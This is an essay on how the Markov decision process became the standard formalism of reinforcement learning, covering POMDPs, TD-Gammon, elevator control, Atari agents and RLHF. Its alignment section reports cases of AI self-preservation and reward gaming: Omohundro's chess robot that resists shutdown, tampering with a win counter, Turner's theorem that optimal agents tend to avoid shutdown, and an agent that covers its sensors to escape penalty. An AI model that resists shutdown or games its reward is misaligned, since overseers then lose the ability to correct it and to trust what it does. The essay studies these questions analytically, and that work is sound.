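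The largest problem that Cassandra and colleagues tried had 23 states and 11 observations. Four years later, the 1998 paper described the witness algorithm as impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations, although approximate methods had produced a very good solution to a navigation problem with 89 states.

The paper also addresses planning rather than learning. Its agent starts with a complete and correct model of the world, and it needs the model's transition and observation probabilities even to update its beliefs. An agent that learns by trial and error does not start with these probabilities. Kaelbling and colleagues left acquiring a model to other work. POMDPs thus extended the MDP to hidden states in principle, but did not give Q-learning a practical way to deal with them.

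### Backgammon and elevators

Meanwhile, programs that learned from simulated experience handled problems with far more states by computing approximate solutions. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a program for backgammon, a game with more than 10²⁰ positions. Barto recalls an estimate that a single sweep of dynamic programming through them would have taken the fastest computers of the time over 1,000 years. TD-Gammon needed more than a million games against itself. It focused on positions that arise in play, and its neural network applied what it learned to similar positions.

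The program played both sides, scoring every legal move with the network and choosing the one with the highest score. TD(λ) adjusted the network after each move. The first games were random and could last thousands of moves, but the program soon learned basic tactics. After 200,000 games with only the raw board as input, it matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games. Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-designed features to the input of later versions, so part of their strength came from human knowledge. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

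Backgammon suits the MDP well: both players see the whole board, and earlier moves don't affect what can happen next. Elevators are a worse fit. Crites and Barto, in *Improving Elevator Performance Using Reinforcement Learning*, simulated four elevators in a ten-story building at the evening rush hour. Counting only the buttons and the approximate positions and directions of the cars gives 2¹⁸ × 2⁴⁰ × 18⁴ states, or more than 10²². The task departs from a plain MDP in several ways:

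- The controller can't see where waiting passengers want to go.
- Passengers arrive at rates that change during the rush hour.
- Events happen in continuous time, so the discount has to depend on how long each step lasts.
- A separate Q-learning agent runs each car, so each agent's surroundings change as the others learn.

The agents learned from 60,000 hours of simulated operation, which took four days of computing. On traffic going down to the lobby, passengers waited an average of 14.7 seconds with the better version and 21.4 seconds with a method similar to those in many real elevators. The best of the other controllers averaged 15.1 seconds, but it used information about queue lengths that a real system would not have. The agents' advantage over the most sophisticated controllers was small, and when some passengers also traveled up, one of those controllers left fewer people waiting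 for more than a minute than the agents did.

Barto later tried to write down the transition probabilities of this system but couldn't. Grouping similar states didn't help, because the probabilities depended on how arriving passengers, button presses and moving cars interacted. The learner worked without them because the simulator supplied each next state. A researcher could therefore use the MDP to describe a problem and justify an algorithm without fully specifying the MDP, which made the formalism much easier to adopt.

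### Atari games

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, were equally free in defining the state. Their program learned to play Atari video games from screen images. A single image of the table-tennis game Pong doesn't show the ball's direction, so, like the pole's angle alone, it is not a Markov state. The researchers acknowledged this and defined the state as the entire sequence of images and actions so far. Any game that must end then becomes a finite MDP, because the state includes everything the player has seen and done. But there are far too many sequences to list in a table, and their varying length makes them hard to feed into a neural network. In practice, the network received only the last four processed frames. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, explains that these frames let the network detect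 movement.

The program used a variant of Q-learning. It stored its experiences and trained on random samples of them, partly to reduce the risk that its values would diverge. It outperformed all earlier learning methods on six of the seven games tested and a human expert on three.

Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, examined how well four frames approximated the state in 49 Atari games, and found none in which four frames left something important hidden. They also built a version that received one frame at a time and used a recurrent layer to carry information from step to step. Across nine games it had no systematic advantage over the four-frame network, scoring 2,875 against 519 on Frostbite but 3,269 against 6,923 on Beam Rider. After both had trained on normal games, the recurrent version coped better when frames were blanked out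 at random during testing.

The choice of games favored the four-frame state. Hausknecht and Stone point out that Blackjack, in which the dealer's cards are hidden, would certainly be a POMDP, but the standard Atari emulator for research did not support the game.

### What the programs competed against

None of these studies compared a program based on the MDP with one based on a rival formalism. The elevator study compared its agents with hand-designed controllers, and the Atari study compared its program with other learning methods on the same games. The programs' success shows that the MDP was good enough to build on, but not that another formalism would have done worse.

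The nearest thing to a direct test comes from backgammon. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) trained a similar network without TD learning. They made small random changes to its weights, played the altered network against the original, and moved the original's weights slightly toward the altered ones if the altered network won enough games. The trained network typically won about 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately strong public program, and 45% at best. Pollack and Blair concluded that TD-Gammon owed much of its success to backgammon itself. The dice force a learner to explore, and a losing player usually still has a real chance to recover, so there is almost always something to learn from the next move.

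Tesauro replied in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (1998). He tested a TD network of almost the same design against Pubeval, and it won nearly 56% of its games. He estimated that this difference is about as large as the gap between an average human player and a world-class one. TD learning therefore contributed a good deal, even though a much cruder method also did well at backgammon. But the test compared two ways of adjusting a network's weights, and both learners played the same game and took the board position as the state.

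## The written record: textbooks and writing on AI alignment

While researchers were still comparing learning methods, the surveys and textbooks that introduced newcomers to the field settled on the MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, listed "establishing the foundations of the field via Markov decision theory" among the field's central issues. They defined reinforcement learning as the problem of an agent learning behavior by trial and error, and introduced the MDP when they turned to delayed rewards. They also described a rival approach, used by genetic algorithms, that searches directly among policies without estimating values. They mostly set it aside because it does not use the problem's special structure, but wrote that it was not yet clear which approach was best in which circumstances.

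Sutton and Barto (1998) defined the field more strictly in their textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*. They counted any method well suited to the reinforcement learning problem as reinforcement learning, but did not specify that problem as the optimal control of MDPs until the third chapter. They excluded evolutionary methods, which do not learn while interacting with the environment. The second edition (2018) includes the MDP in its definition on the opening pages. With the field defined this way, researchers naturally use the MDP almost everywhere in it.

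The convention still holds. *Reinforcement Learning: From First Principles to Reasoning Models* (Bista, 2026) introduces MDPs in its second chapter, before any learning algorithm. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends Sutton and Barto's book as the "definitive reference".

Powell (2019), in *From Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control*, called the adoption of the MDP "purely historical". According to Powell, Sutton and Barto started from a mouse exploring a maze, which was easier to connect to the discrete states of an MDP than to the language of control engineering. Powell prefers the engineers' notation, in which a function computes the next state from the current state, the decision and any random event. For a shop's stock, the function takes one line: next stock = max(0, stock + order − demand). An MDP for the same shop, with 100 stock levels and 20 order sizes, needs 100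 × 100 × 20 = 200,000 transition probabilities. Powell observes that researchers state the problem as an MDP and then program the function.

The elevator study fits this description, since Barto could not write down its transition probabilities. But Powell's history is doubtful. Sutton and Barto's best-known early program balanced a pole, a control problem with continuous measurements, and the extensive treatment of the link to the MDP came from Watkins' thesis. Barto counts that link to optimal control among the most important outcomes of modern research on reinforcement learning. His view is compatible with Powell's. The link brought the Bellman equation into the field, but control engineers have their own version of it, so Powell's notation might have brought the same benefit.

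### The agent in writing on alignment

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Some of its best-known early arguments did not use the MDP. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will develop tendencies such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources, unless their designers counteract these tendencies. The argument rests on expected utility theory, in which an agent assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

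Omohundro gave the reason for this choice in a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, wasting time and energy without becoming better off by its own standards. An AI system that can modify itself has an incentive to remove such weaknesses, and in the limit it becomes an agent that maximizes expected utility. Omohundro's example is a chess robot that resists being switched off because it could then play no more games.

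The talk also covers a problem specific to reward. If the chess robot's goal is to raise its internal win counter, it can change the counter without playing, which would achieve nothing if its goal were to win actual games. In 2011 Daniel Dewey made a related objection to reinforcement learning as a whole, arguing that a reinforcement learner's goal of maximizing expected reward does not match human goals. He proposed agents that learn which utility function to maximize.

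AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, maximizes reward but doesn't assume an MDP. It bases each choice on its entire history of actions, observations and rewards, so it needs no state that summarizes the past. To predict what comes next, it averages over all computable environments consistent with that history, giving more weight to simpler ones.

The MDP and its extensions are more prominent in work from 2016 and 2017. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. At first only the human knows the reward function, so the robot has to infer it from what the human does. The researchers showed that finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a POMDP. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Jan Leike and colleagues defined a set of small test environments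 as MDPs, some of them partially observable. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, recounts how an agent that was supposed to water tomatoes, and lost reward for every dry one it could see, put a bucket over its head.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, is less formal. It often uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning to discuss accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase, but does not rely on a single mathematical model. The researchers gave the growing promise of reinforcement learning as one reason for focusing on accidents. Stuart Russell's "standard model", described in *Human Compatible* (2019), is broader still. It means building machines that optimize a fixed objective supplied by people. An MDP agent is one example, and Russell finds the same pattern in control theory and economics.

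Most of these works involve an agent that maximizes something. The MDP is one way to describe such an agent, and in this small selection it appears mainly where researchers wanted an algorithm or an experiment. The maximizing agent could therefore reasonably be called alignment's default, but it would be too strong to say that the MDP agent became the default.

The audience could also influence the choice of formalism. *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning*, a blog post about joint work with Jan Leike and Laurent Orseau, concerns AI systems that learn human values. Its author planned to present part of the work at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and so stated the problem as a POMDP without a reward function. The post adds that the results could generally be restated in terms of expected utility. Convenience probably mattered too, though this is an inference. There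 were already decades of theorems about optimal policies for MDPs, and researchers could run existing learning algorithms on any problem they expressed as one.

### A theorem about power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) used these theorems to make part of Omohundro's argument precise. Suppose, for example, that an agent will end up permanently in one of four states. One action leads to a particular end state, and another lets the agent choose later among the other three. All four take the same number of steps to reach, and the agent receives no reward on the way. If the rewards of the end states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so keeping three states open is optimal with probability 3/4. If the single end state represents being switched off, avoiding it is optimal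 for most reward functions.

The conclusion doesn't depend on random rewards. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four states, and in 18 of them the highest reward falls on one of the three states the agent kept open. Turner and colleagues generalize this reasoning. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, then under suitable conditions most reward functions favor the action that leaves more options.

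They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from it:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V\*(s) − R(s) ]

Here V\*(s) is the value of s under the best policy for a reward function R, and E is the average over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't influence. The factor in front converts a discounted sum into an average reward per step. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay where it is or move permanently to one other state, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

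The MDP supplied every part of this definition. Its transition probabilities determine which states the agent can reach, its reward functions stand for possible goals, and its optimal values measure how well the agent can achieve each goal. According to Thorstad, most other power-seeking theorems build on the same model.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, a reward that depends only on the state, and an agent that follows an optimal policy. The probability that keeping options open is optimal also depends on how long the end states take to reach. Suppose that the three end states in the example take one step longer to reach, that rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that γ is 0.5. Keeping options open is then optimal only if the highest of the three rewards is more than twice the reward of the single end state, and the probability of this is 3/8, down from 3/4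 without the delay. Turner and colleagues state their result about larger sets of end states for agents that maximize average reward, which a finite delay does not affect.

A count of reward functions also doesn't predict which ones engineers will choose. If a designer rewards an agent only for being switched off, switching off is optimal. Turner and colleagues make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI could become plausible.

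Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this is enough to predict catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank for it, because fairness and other people's welfare matter too. To predict catastrophe, one has to show that AI agents would want power so much that they would disempower humanity to get it. An MDP's reward function can combine such competing concerns in a single number. But the theorem counts the reward functions that favor an action, and we can't tell from this count alone how much harm an agent would accept.

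Thorstad also asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the search for a cancer cure. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is weak evidence of how an agent would behave, because a model can give the right answer in conversation and still act differently when pursuing a task.

### Whether reward is the agent's goal

Sutton and Barto write that a reinforcement learning agent's sole objective is to maximize its total reward in the long run. In the 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", Alexander Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorem, rejected this as a description of trained agents. Reward changes the agent's weights during training and makes some behavior more likely, but the trained agent does not necessarily aim to get reward.

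In the 1983 pole-balancing program, for example, the failure signal shaped the actor's weights, but the actor had no estimate of future reward when it chose a push. A Q-learning agent is closer to the textbook description because it chooses actions by their estimated future reward.

One reply is that training favors behavior that earns reward, so a well-trained agent will act much like one that wants reward. This is reasonable in situations like those in training but can fail in others. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

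This objection doesn't undermine the power-seeking theorem mathematically, because an optimal policy maximizes reward by definition, whatever the agent wants. It becomes a problem when someone applies the theorem to a trained system. Turner and colleagues left that step to future work, and a later chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

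### Objections to the formalism itself

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) criticize three assumptions that the MDP encourages. They want researchers to stop focusing on modeling the environment at the expense of modeling the agent. The definition of an MDP describes the environment in detail but includes nothing about the agent except its available actions. They also want researchers to stop treating learning as the search for a solution to a task. A finite MDP with discounting always has an optimal policy, and an agent that has found it has nothing left to learn. Finally, they want a more nuanced version of the reward hypothesis, the claim that maximizing a reward signal can express every goal. An MDP expresses the goal through a single reward number at each step.

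Abel and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions helped the field develop. Students still learn the reward hypothesis as part of their introduction to reinforcement learning. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), for example, opens its chapter on MDPs with it.

In 2025 Michael Bowling and Esraa Elelimy argued that the MDP is a poor foundation for continual learning, in which an agent never stops adapting. They proposed modeling the environment using whole histories, as Hutter had done with AIXI. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore had acknowledged part of the problem in 1996. They assumed fixed transition probabilities, but admitted in a footnote that this "may be disappointing", since changing environments are one of the reasons for building learning systems. They defended the assumption by noting that many of the algorithms still worked in slowly changing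 environments, although there was little theory about such cases.

A defender of the MDP could instead define the state as the entire history, as Mnih and colleagues did for Atari games. But an agent that is never reset then never visits the same state twice, so the convergence theorem for Q-learning, which requires infinitely many visits to each state, no longer applies.

### Language models

Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on the method, traces it to the study of human preferences, deep learning, and a group of fields that includes optimal control and reinforcement learning.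 This training can be described as an MDP in more than one way.

The simplest description has only one step, in which the prompt is the state, the complete response is the action and the score is the reward. Because no state follows, the Bellman equation reduces to V(s) = maxₐ R(s, a), and the problem of delayed reward does not arise.

A token-level MDP divides the response into tokens, the words or word fragments that the model produces one at a time. The state is the prompt and all the tokens so far, each action adds a token, and the reward is zero until the response is complete. The state is Markov because it contains the whole text. Without discounting, the total reward is the same as in the one-step description, so both rank policies in the same order. Unlike the one-step description, the token-level version lets a learner estimate the value of an unfinished response and assign credit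 to individual tokens, much as the pole-balancer's critic did for individual pushes. Discounting would distort the task. With γ = 0.99, a reward at the end of a 500-token response would shrink to less than 1% of its value, so training would strongly favor short responses.

A POMDP better fits a model that acts over many turns, for example by running commands on a computer or asking a user questions. The model observes the output of its commands and the user's words, but not the rest of the computer's state or the user's intentions. It doesn't have to compute an explicit belief state and can base each action on the text so far, as the Atari network based its actions on the last four frames.

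*Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) still uses the MDP to introduce single-agent reinforcement learning. Bista uses the same basic notation for language models and extends it to cover rewards based on human preferences and objectives that depend on automatic checks of the model's answers.
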